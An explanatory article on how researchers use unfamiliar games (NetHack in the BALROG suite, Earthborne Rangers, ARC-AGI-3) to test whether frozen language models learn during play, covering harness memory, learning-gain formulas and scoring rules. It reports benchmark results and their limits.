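# Unfamiliar games as tests of whether frozen language models learn while they play

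## What it means for a frozen model to learn while it plays

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally leave the weights unchanged once training ends, and a model whose weights stay fixed during use is called frozen. A frozen model may still learn during a task, in the sense that its behaviour improves, because it can read a record of what has happened so far and write notes or programs for later use. Researchers use games to measure how much it improves. Games produce a score, testers can repeat them under fixed conditions, and some are so obscure or new that a model is unlikely to have memorised how to win.

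The research group Epoch AI, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), gave two reasons to care whether a model learns while it plays. A system that learned unfamiliar tasks while doing them could become useful at work it did badly at first. It would also be harder to check for dangerous capabilities before release, since it could acquire them afterwards.

Within-run learning here means improvement during a run that comes from experience gained in that run, with the weights unchanged. A run is one continuous test of an agent, and it may contain several levels or complete playthroughs. *Sensi* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, distinguishes within-run learning from test-time compute and test-time training. With test-time compute, a model spends longer thinking before it answers, which may improve the current move without leaving anything it can use on the next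 one. With test-time training, a system updates its weights on the test problem itself. This technique reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of a 2024 contest, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But a system that updates its weights is no longer frozen, so this result cannot show what a frozen model can do.

### Where a discovery goes

A language model retains nothing by itself between moves, so other software has to give it the text it needs each time it acts. This software, called the harness, shows the model the game, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. The context window is the text the model can read at one time when it chooses its next action. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context window from the information the agent could reach by opening a file. It puts the window at roughly 100,000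 to a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and the reachable files at ten million or more.

Suppose an agent faces a puzzle game on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions. On turn 1, the harness sends the board as text. The model writes some private reasoning, which is not part of its reply, and then replies with an action, a click on the cell at (39,4). On turn 2, the new board arrives and a purple bar is one cell shorter. In its private reasoning, the model infers that the cell is a button that shortens the bar, guesses that the bar has to end level with a grey marker, and plans four more clicks, but its reply contains only the next click.

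So far, the discovery exists only in the model's private reasoning from turn 2. If the harness discards that reasoning, the model can still see the boards and the clicks in turn 3, but it has to work out again what the button does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this happening to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights that had led to them. The remedy, called retained reasoning, is to keep the model's private reasoning from earlier turns available in later ones.

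A model can also preserve the discovery by writing it into the visible reply, if the harness carries replies forward. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, relies on this in its Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes that a later OpenAI model wrote under these conditions. One of them reads "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)", which matches operations to the cells of the controls that perform them. Each entry records, in a few characters, the same kind of discovery as the button in the invented example. ARC Prize's second setup, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the model provider's own retained reasoning and, for long games, compaction.

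Compaction is meant for later in the run, when the history becomes too long for the harness. OpenAI gives the limit of the original harness as 175,000 characters. A board has 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell the history has room for about forty boards, and by turn 60 the opening turns no longer fit. A harness with rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages, including turn 2. Compaction replaces the long history with a summary so the run can continue. Information about the button survives if the summary includes it, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter. If the summary records the button but omits a failed theory about the grey marker, the agent may test that theory again. Fox and colleagues describe a general trade-off between a shorter record, which is easier to search, and the risk of losing a detail that turns out to matter only later.

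Files avoid the deletion, but a log on disk that holds every board of the game has no effect on play until the agent opens it and finds the right line. Agents that can run code can also turn a discovery into a program. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in the harness that Fox and colleagues had built, the model wrote a maze solver for a maze game with guards, then a combat solver, then a script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A rule written as code can be corrected in ways that a sentence in a notebook often cannot. Storage alone does not guarantee better play. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that retained experience reduced repeated exploration but could also encourage agents to skip checks that the current task needed.

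Whether this counts as learning is disputed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls such an agent a "frozen novice" because every session starts from the same weights, however many experiences it logs, and its competence without the log never changes. That is correct, and it is a real limit. Without its notes, the agent in the example would have to find the button again tomorrow. But the paper also grants that performance with the notes may improve substantially. The games measure this assisted performance, which is what an employer would pay for and what a safety tester would have to worry about.

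### Three reasons for a higher score

A model released in December could beat a model released in June at some game for several reasons. The newer model may have known more beforehand, because its training data contained more about this game or similar ones. It may reason better, making better choices from the same position with the same information. Or it may learn more from play, so that what happened on turn 50 improves what it does on turn 500. Only the last is within-run learning, and a leaderboard of final scores doesn't show which of these explains the win.

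The confusion is not hypothetical. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported on an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, which it had models play many times in a row. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, models from the year before. A chart of scores against release dates would have suggested that models were getting better at learning the game. In fact the newer models simply started higher, and Epoch AI saw no evidence at that time that the ability to learn during play had improved at all. (Later models have changed that picture.)

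The obvious correction is to subtract. Learning gain is the score after practice minus the score of the same model without practice:

G = P − U

where P is the practised score and U the unpractised one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use the same idea problem by problem. They run a system once with its accumulated history and once from a fresh start, and take the difference in reward on each problem. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system appears in both terms and cancels.

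In a hypothetical test, a game offers 20 objectives. Each model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. In a separate run, each model plays only two games, with no practice.

| | Practice games | Games that count | Practised score (P) | Unpractised score (U) | Learning gain (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 8, 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
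| Model B | 12, 11, 12, 12, 11, 12, 11, 12 | 12, 11 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Model B wins every game against model A, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs the game played well now. But it learned nothing from eight games of practice. It left eight objectives unclaimed at the end, as it had at the start, while model A doubled its score.

Raw gain is limited by the starting score, since a model that begins at 18 out of 20 cannot gain more than 2. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the distance between the unpractised score and the maximum. By this measure, model A gains 4 of its 16 available points, or 25%, and model B gains 0 of 8. Their results show that score and learning can differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad achieved 18.2% of its available improvement, yet its reward was only 3.5% of the way from a fixed reference level to the maximum. With its full history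 in the context window, the same model achieved 25.4% of its available improvement, and its reward was 22.3% of the way to the maximum. The weights were identical in both cases, so a learning gain is a property of the model and its harness together.

Comparing the first games of a run with the last can overstate learning, because an agent that knows its early games do not count may use them to experiment. Its early scores will then be low for reasons other than ignorance. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* therefore tests the unpractised model in a separate run of two playthroughs, with an instruction to score as high as possible at once. People cannot forget a game and start over, so for human players Epoch AI compares the last two playthroughs with the first two. It concedes that this may inflate the human figures, although the transcripts it reviewed showed people making an earnest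 effort from the start.

The subtraction is still rough. A model can learn during its first playthrough, and that learning raises U, so it is counted as something the model already knew. The formula also doesn't separate prior knowledge from better reasoning, since both raise U. Both also affect P more than U, because a model that reasons well will probably learn more from a defeat, and one that knows the genre has a better idea of what to look for. A positive learning gain is therefore good evidence that practice helped, but weaker evidence of why it helped.

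### What a model can know before it starts

Subtraction requires a score from before practice. A test that scores only a first encounter does not supply one, so the tester has to choose a game about which the model could have known very little. This approach draws heavily on the work of François Chollet, an AI researcher who proposed in 2019 that the field had been measuring the wrong thing. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes account of priors (what the system has at the outset), experience (how much exposure it gets) and generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the new tasks lie from what it has met). On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can raise a system's skill as far as the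 budget allows.

Efficiency is closely related to learning gain, but they are different quantities. If a model C gained 4 objectives after a single practice game, its learning gain would equal model A's, but it would have needed an eighth of the practice. Chollet's notion also covers a shorter span than learning a skill in the everyday sense, which can mean getting better over weeks. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of his original puzzles, points out that the "experience" there consists of a few worked demonstrations and the "skill" is the rule that a solver infers from them.

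Asawa and colleagues state that, in practice, such a test must require learning something that can't be recovered from general training. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a stronger model from a system that learns. The games used in this field vary widely in how well they meet this requirement.

Pokémon is a poor test of whether a frozen model can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. Players have published its rules, maps and complete walkthroughs for decades, and a model trained on much of the internet was very likely trained on these too. An agent still has to keep track of where it is and what it has tried, but it doesn't have to discover how the game works.

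NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The program generates a new dungeon for each game, so no model can have memorised the map. But players have documented the rules in great detail, and Fox and colleagues describe NetHack as a game whose conventions an agent is likely to know. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model has worked out unfamiliar rules. The game can test whether an agent stays oriented in a new dungeon over thousands of actions, and whether it learns from earlier deaths.

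In Earthborne Rangers, the model also has the rules, because it is given the rulebook, but it lacks strategy. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, and notes that the internet offers little useful advice on playing this version well. The rulebook does not bias the comparison, since the practised and unpractised models both have it. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, uses the same control by giving its baseline agent search access to about 700 policy documents, so that any further improvement must come from memory of past cases.

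ARC-AGI-3 goes furthest, because it withholds both the rules and the goal. Its designers also tried to remove the usual hints. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Players still need some knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, and that some of them pursue goals. Chollet's definition allows for that, provided people and machines can both be expected to have it.

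This purity has a drawback. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle instead of intelligence in general. The objection applies somewhat to ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and deterministic and have definite endings, as ARC Prize itself acknowledges. It applies much less to NetHack, which is long and messy, but a tester can never be sure how much of a good NetHack performance came from the training data.

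## NetHack and the BALROG suite

NetHack is a single-player computer game in which a character goes down through a dungeon to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor. The screen is a grid of text symbols, with @ for the player's character, letters for monsters, and punctuation marks for floors, doors and items. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) explain in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that the player must take the Amulet from a high priest at the bottom, climb back to the top, cross a further set of levels called the Elemental Planes, and offer the Amulet at the altar of the character's own god. Players call this ascending. Fox and colleagues count more than 50 levels on the way down and say that a successful game often takes tens of thousands of actions.

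The map of each new dungeon shows only what the character has explored so far. The effects of some items stay hidden even after the character picks them up. A potion may appear in the character's pack as a "ruby potion", and what ruby potions do changes from one game to the next. A player can find out by drinking one. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a player who identifies a potion of paralysis by drinking it and later throws the same kind at an enemy. This is within-run learning on a small scale, and training data cannot supply it, because no NetHack guide can list what ruby potions do in a particular game.

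Death in NetHack is permanent, and a character can die from fighting, starving, choking from overeating or eating something rotten. People take years to master the game. Ryan and colleagues write that reading the source code to work out how to win is "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts. They count only two wins by computer programs before 2020, both on an earlier version of the game, and one of the programs won by predicting the game's random numbers.

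### Six games and one average

BALROG, short for "Benchmarking Agentic LLM and VLM Reasoning On Games", combines NetHack with five easier games. A VLM is a language model that also accepts images. Programs generate new instances of every game, so an agent is unlikely to meet the same one twice. The turn counts and mastery times below are orders of magnitude from Paglieri and colleagues.

| Game | What the agent has to do | Turns | Time for a person to master | Score |
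|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow an instruction such as "go to the blue ball" in a small grid | 10 | Seconds | 0 or 100 |
| TextWorld | Explore rooms described in words, find a coin, cook food | 100 | Minutes | Share of the task completed |
| Crafter | Gather resources, make tools and stay alive in a world like Minecraft's | 1,000 | Hours | Share of 22 milestones |
| Baba Is AI | Solve puzzles by pushing word blocks that change the rules | 100 | Hours | 0 or 100 |
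| MiniHack | Complete short tasks built from NetHack's parts, such as mazes, fights and box-pushing puzzles | 100 | Hours | 0 or 100 |
| NetHack | Win the full game | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years | Progression score, 0 to 100 |

Each test opens with a prompt that explains the rules and lists the available actions. On every turn, the harness sends a description of the scene, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and the model answers with its next action in words. For NetHack, a translation program turns the screen into sentences about the surroundings, the inventory and the character's condition, and the harness adds the map in keyboard characters. If the model names an action that doesn't exist, the harness reports the error and plays a default, which may be to do nothing or to step north. The standard agent's prompt includes its last 16 observations and actions.

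Models can also receive an image of the current scene. In 2024, adding images often lowered their scores. GPT-4o's score on BabyAI fell from 77.6% with text alone to 62.0% with text and images, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 82%.

According to Epoch AI's summary of the method, *BALROG*, models attempt each task between 5 and 25 times. The main score on Paglieri and colleagues' public leaderboard is the average over the games. Readers can infer almost nothing about NetHack performance from it. GPT-4o averaged 32.34% in 2024. Its 77.6% on BabyAI contributed 12.9 percentage points to that average, and its 0.37% on NetHack contributed 0.06. A model that scored 100% on the other five games and 0% on NetHack would average 83.3%. Failures unrelated to how well a model plays also affect the average. Google's interface flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so Gemini 1.5 Pro scored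 0% on that game and 21.0% overall. It averaged 25.2% over the other five games.

A rise in the average BALROG score may therefore not reflect any progress on NetHack. If the average rises from 30% to 50%, the most likely reason is that models have become better at Crafter and the short puzzles.

### How human games set the NetHack score

Players earn points in NetHack by killing monsters, collecting gold, eating and so on. BALROG's designers did not use these points because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million, according to *NetHack Learning Environment*, the project's page on the game. They wanted a number that tracks how close a player is to winning, and they based it on records of human games.

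Each record gave the dungeon levels a player reached, the experience levels the character gained, and whether the player won. (Experience levels run from 1 to 30 and rise mainly through killing monsters.) For each dungeon level, the designers worked out how often people who reached it went on to win. In simplified form:

p(d) = W / N(d)

Here N(d) is the number of games that reached level d or deeper, and W is the number of wins. W is the same at every depth because a player must reach the bottom to win. A second curve gives the corresponding value for each experience level. The agent's progression score is the higher of its values on the two curves. By definition, a character at dungeon level 1 and experience level 1 scores 0%, and ascension scores 100%.

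The formula makes the score grow unevenly. In an invented set of 1,000 human games with 10 wins, suppose 500 players reach level 5, 250 reach level 10, 40 reach level 25 and 20 reach level 40. The scores at those levels are 2%, 4%, 25% and 50%. Half the remaining players drop out between levels 5 and 10, and half again between levels 25 and 40, but the score rises by 2 points over the first stretch and 25 over the second. An agent that goes one level deeper gains almost nothing if few human players die between those two levels.

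In the best single game of the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with images, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. It averaged 0.48% over five games, with a standard error also of 0.48%, which is what one game at 2.4% and four at zero would produce. At the bottom of the scale, then, descending two floors and gaining three experience levels was apparently worth about 2.4 percentage points.

Higher scores also need careful reading. A score of 25% means that a quarter of the people who got that far went on to win, not that the agent covered a quarter of the dungeon or had a 25% chance of winning. Many of those people arrived with good armour and a plan, but an agent that runs down every staircase it finds gets the same credit even if its character is about to die. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a paper on language agents, points out that players also backtrack and enter side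 branches such as the Gnomish Mines. A player who climbs two floors to fetch something useful gains nothing on this scale until the character later sets a new record. The paper still uses the score as its main measure of progress, which is reasonable because the game's own points are a worse measure.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The first results were close to zero. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, had the best average in 2024 at 1.57%, with a standard error of 0.40 over five games. BALROG lists GPT-4o next at 0.37%, and four of its nine text-only entries scored 0%. But Paglieri and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the nearest rival and describe o1-preview as close to three times better. These results are now old, but they are averages under one fixed harness, so they are easier to compare than much of what came later.

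In January 2026 a blogger who writes as Kenny reported on a harness built only for NetHack, which Fox and colleagues call Glyphbox. A model using it can call ready-made commands to find a path or explore a level, so it doesn't have to steer the character square by square. The model also keeps explicit notes, and the harness drops old observations as new ones arrive. The best of 37 games with GPT-5.2 scored 12.56%.

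Fox and colleagues also report that the highest score among the games released with BALROG's leaderboard is 20.61%, from the best of five games by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their own agent reached 25.66% in its best first game. It ran GPT-5.6 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could use code to search a complete log of past play.

| Model | Harness | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | BALROG's standard agent | 5 | 1.57% on average |
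| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox | 37 | 12.56% at best |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG leaderboard entry | 5 | 20.61% at best |
| GPT-5.6 | Codex with a searchable log | 10 | 25.66% at best |

The entries in the last column are not directly comparable, because the first is an average and the others are records, which tend to rise with the number of games played. If a system has a one-in-ten chance of passing 20% in any given game, its best score has about a 41% chance of passing 20% over five games, 65% over ten and 98% over 37. GPT-6 Astra's average over its five games could be anywhere from 4.1%, if it scored nothing in the other four, to just under 20.6%. Even the low end is well above o1-preview's 1.57%, so models clearly improved, though it is harder to say by how much.

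The gap between the last two rows means even less, because one row covers ten games and the other five, and the models and tools also differ. The GPT-5.6 agent could write programs, and it submitted up to 30 actions at a time, with the harness stopping the batch whenever the character took damage or a new monster appeared. Fox and colleagues report that every agent they tried was weak in first games, and that the log brought only a modest improvement over the same coding agent without it. The log was probably not the main reason for the 25.66% game.

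### The first win

On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on a public server after 37,140 game turns, playing a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. It was the model's third attempt, and the first had come close to winning.

In January, Kenny was convinced that a win would need a carefully handcrafted harness. This time the model, Astra, wrote the harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness sent actions in batches, used helper programs for tedious work and stored its memory in files. Astra was allowed to consult outside references during play, including NetHack's source code.

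An ascension scores 100% on BALROG's scale by definition, but this game does not belong on BALROG's leaderboard because its harness, tools and reference material were different. It does show that a frozen model can finish NetHack, so the 2024 scores are not an upper limit on what such models can do.

Ryan and colleagues, who work at the software-testing company Antithesis, question how impressive the win was. They call the victories of bots and AI systems so far, including Astra's, "skin-of-their-teeth affairs", with lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They have a rival method to promote, a system that finds a winning path in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. But it searches through the possible states of the game, which is a different feat from playing one life through to the end. Their complaint about luck still seems fair to me, since one win in three attempts is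 little evidence of how often Astra would succeed with a weaker character.

The win also doesn't measure learning, because Astra already had good knowledge of NetHack and could look up the rest. Its first attempt nearly succeeded, so it probably had much of the ability before the second and third attempts.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The most quoted finding of the 2024 tests is that models ended games in ways they could have avoided. Soon after starting, they often walked up the staircase on the first level, which takes the character out of the dungeon and ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked the same models in a separate conversation what happens if a player leaves that way, they answered correctly. Models also died from eating rotten food, which they identified as dangerous when asked, and from overeating, even though the prompt advised against it. Paglieri and colleagues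 call this the "knowing-doing gap". Kenny has also seen models explain a monster or item correctly and then play as if they knew nothing about it.

Such a gap can have more than one cause. One is that a question about rotten food mentions rot, which cues the right answer. When the model eats during play, the game displays a prompt to choose an item, with a letter or two as options, and nothing on the screen mentions rot. The model has to consider rot without a cue at the right moment, among thousands of moments when something else matters more.

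Eating rotten food may also be partly a memory problem. A corpse is safe to eat when it is fresh, so the player has to know when the monster died. If it died 40 turns ago, an agent that sees only its last 16 observations can no longer see the death. The model may therefore know the rule but not the corpse's age. The staircase mistake is better evidence that models failed to use available information, because the status line shows the current dungeon level on every turn. The same is true of overeating after a warning in the prompt.

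Later harnesses make scores harder to interpret because they supply the missing reminders. Fox and colleagues told their NetHack agents never to take the up staircase on level 1, and to eat only corpses that were fresh or known to be safe. They also explained when to pray and why not to rest near an enemy. These instructions are sensible if the aim is to test memory over a long game, since a run that ends on turn 50 can't do that. But a higher score under them doesn't show that the newer model would have avoided the old mistakes unprompted.

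### What a low score can mean

When a NetHack game ends on level 3, the results show little about why. The agent may have misread the map, planned badly, blundered into a fight or failed to learn from what had just happened. The smaller games in BALROG help separate these causes because each leaves out some of NetHack's difficulties.

Models struggled in 2024 partly because they misread spatial layouts. In BabyAI, where nothing attacks and a task takes about ten turns, they had trouble placing one object next to another. In a MiniHack task about fighting in corridors, they often ended up cornered. A player that can't tell which squares are adjacent will lose fights in NetHack no matter how much it knows about monsters.

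The models were worse at planning. None solved any of MiniHack's Boxoban puzzles, in which a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out and the attempt is lost. Boxoban has no hidden rules or hunger, so the failures probably came from not thinking ahead or from trouble reading the grid. In TextWorld, agents looking for a coin returned to rooms they had already searched and missed others. This may also be poor planning, or the agents may have forgotten where they had been, since a long search can exceed the 16-observation history.

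The MiniHack quests came closest to testing learning. In them, an agent can cross a river of lava if it works out that a wand of cold or a ring of levitation will help. Paglieri and colleagues saw no model do this, which they list under discovering and using game mechanics. But a model's training data might include NetHack guides that explain the wand, so failing to use it could equally be another case of a model not applying knowledge it already has.

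One comparison suggests that learning was not the main bottleneck, at least in the early results. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview did about three times as well as the next best model, although all the models had the same 16 observations. It did more reasoning before each move, which is test-time compute and not within-run learning. With only five games per model, the size of the advantage is uncertain, and o1-preview still died near the top of the dungeon. But the result suggests that early agents died from bad decisions long before they reached the point where remembering lessons from thousands of turns earlier could have helped.

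Astra scored 20.61% at best on the leaderboard, but won the game when it had files, code and the game's source to consult. These were single best results under very different conditions, so they don't show which of the additions mattered. They do show that a low score may not reflect the limit of what a model can do.

### What sixteen observations leave out

A window of 16 observations covers a whole game of BabyAI, but only 0.16% of a 10,000-turn NetHack game and 0.016% of a 100,000-turn one. Paglieri and colleagues used the same window size for all six games for consistency, but let anyone who submits an agent change it. Cost was an obstacle to much longer histories in 2024. The researchers estimated that a single demonstration game of NetHack could take more than 700,000 tokens, and judged experiments with whole games in the prompt infeasible.

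The standard agent is a little less forgetful than these fractions suggest, because NetHack's screen displays some of what the player has already discovered. The map shows the explored parts of the current level, and once the character has identified a potion, the inventory lists it by its real name for the rest of the game. An agent that identified the ruby potion by drinking one 500 turns ago can therefore still read what it is, and could use that information to decide to throw another at an enemy. The discovery would then have changed its play through the screen, without the model having to remember it.

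The agent also forgets where it left a useful item two floors up, which corridor on an earlier level was a dead end, and what it was trying to do before a fight interrupted it. It can't write any of this down, because the history holds only observations and actions. It can still react sensibly to the last few moves. If it finds a door locked, for example, it can try kicking the door and see whether that works. BALROG can detect this short-term learning, though it will barely affect the progression score.

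Over longer stretches, the setup prevents the model from learning, except from what the screen preserves. A flat result there is not evidence about whether the model could have learned with better notes. The setup also prevents learning from death, NetHack's most instructive event, because the standard agent plays each game separately and carries no lessons from one to the next. An average over five such games therefore measures only unpractised play, and calculating a learning gain would also require a practised score.

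## ARC-AGI-3 and its games with hidden rules

A model may score well on NetHack largely because of what it already knew. ARC Prize tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games with hidden rules and goals, released on March 25, 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent must work out each game for itself and use what it learns on increasingly difficult levels.

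### The grid, the controls and the levels

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while a model receives it as text along with the number of the current level. Some actions produce a sequence of grids that forms a short animation, such as an object sliding across the screen.

A game can offer up to seven controls: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The designers kept the set small so that the hard part would be understanding the game, although a click still has 4,096 possible targets. Nothing in the game moves between turns, and a model's reasoning steps and calls to other programs don't count as actions, so it can think for an hour before pressing a key without penalty.

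The Standard harness opens with a prompt that tells the model it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The rest of the prompt explains that the model should reply with an action and that the harness will carry the whole reply into the next turn. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them and can't see their score during play, so they have no particular reason to limit their actions.

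According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the design, every game has at least six levels and more than one mechanic (a rule about how things in the game behave). The first level is a wordless tutorial that shows what the controls do. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers considered it a mistake for a game to only repeat one mechanic on bigger boards.

ARC Prize describes tu93, for example, one of the public games, as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to work out which are walls, which one is the player's piece and where the piece should go. The obvious experiment is to press a key and see what moves. Once the player has worked out all three, the maze is an ordinary route-finding problem.

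Once there are guards, knowing the route is not enough, because the player also needs to know what happens when the piece meets one. If the guards stand still, a plan is a path through the cells, but if they patrol, the same cell may be safe on one turn and deadly on the next, so the plan has to track time as well as position. A patient player can still predict the patrols, since the games are deterministic and nothing moves until the player acts. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for this game followed the same order, with a separate solver for the patrols. The walls blocked the way throughout, so a player who forgot them would have had to rediscover them while dodging guards.

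### Keeping the games new

The games had to differ from one another and from existing video games. ARC Prize publicly identifies them only by four-character codes such as tu93. It keeps their longer names private because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

The final collection has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. ARC Prize uses the 55 semi-private games to test companies' models through the companies' interfaces, which carries a small risk that the games leak. It reserves the 55 private games for its competition. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reversed the balance, made the private games harder, and left many of their mechanics out of the public set, so that practising on the public games would help less.

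ARC Prize doesn't accept public-set scores as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. It also keeps specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself on a variant of one game, tr87, and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grid well enough, and that harnesses tuned on a few games did not transfer to unseen ones.

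The first conclusion seems right to me, since a model that couldn't read the grid could hardly have reached 97.1%. The second looks weaker now than it did in March. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 98.98% across the whole public set with their own harness. But they could study those games in advance, which is why ARC Prize discounts the public set.

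### Ruling out luck

A game with hidden rules tests understanding only if an agent can't win by pressing buttons at random. This was a practical concern because Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview contest, with a score of 12.58%, using a system called StochasticGoose. The system trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions so that it might win by chance.

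ARC Prize therefore ran random players on every game before release. Each level after the tutorial passed only if random players took a million steps without winning it. A second program mapped each level as a network, with points for the possible states of the game and lines for the actions that lead from one state to another. The program could use this map to calculate or put limits on the chance that random play would succeed. The designers accepted a chance of at most 1 in 10,000.

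Tutorial levels can be easier. For the first level of the public game ls20, the chance is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the general limit. The player has three lives, and the same board with a different number of lives left counts as a different state, so the level's map consists of three near-identical copies.

### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco, choosing members of the public without regard to skill. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Participants got one attempt at each game. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

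ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level on their own. For many accepted games, six or more of the ten did.

The same sessions supplied the human action counts that models have to match. ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions used by people who completed it, leaving out those who gave up. When the number of finishers is even, it takes the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-lowest count.

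### The RHAE formula

ARC Prize's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It combines exploring and playing into one number, the count of actions from first contact to the end of the level. Suppose the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and a level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. Squaring makes waste expensive. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%.

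The score for the whole game is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, because the early levels are easy and sometimes yield to luck:

E = min(C, (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n))

Here n is the number of levels, and C is the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. The final RHAE is the unweighted average of E over all games.

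In an invented game with five levels, an agent finishes four and gets stuck on the last:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The products add up to 7 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 7/15, or 46.7%. It completed 80% of the levels and matched the human baseline on half of those, but the level it missed carried a third of the total weight. Without the squaring, it would have scored 8/15, or 53.3%.

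The cap C doesn't affect the score in this case, because four completed levels allow up to 10/15, or 66.7%. It would matter for an agent that beat the baseline on all four. At 1.15 per level, the average would be 76.7%, and the cap would lower it to 66.7%. Extra speed can therefore make up for waste on another completed level, but not for an unfinished level.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the 1.15 limit inconsistently. The printed formula applies it to the ratio h / a before squaring, which would allow a level score of about 132%. The surrounding text caps the score at 115%, as in the version above. The two versions give the same score unless an agent uses at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so the choice between them doesn't affect weak models' scores and only slightly affects those of strong models.

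ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, mainly to limit the cost of testing. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level at five times the baseline would earn only 4% of the credit. This holds for the level itself, but levels come in order, so a stopped agent also loses the chance to earn credit on later levels.

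Suppose an agent plays level 1 of a five-level game at human pace, needs six times the baseline on level 2, and would then understand the game and play the last three levels at human pace. It would score 87% without the cutoff but scores 6.7% with it. I don't know how often this happens, but it is plausible, because ARC Prize reports that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics. The cutoff is an awkward choice for a test that is supposed to reward learning, because it ends the game for agents that start slowly.

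The score also does not account for the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run under the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize launched the test with the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that for every game, some of the people who tried it completed all the levels. A game can qualify even if eight out of ten people failed, so the 100% is not an ordinary person's score on the scale where AI got 0.26%.

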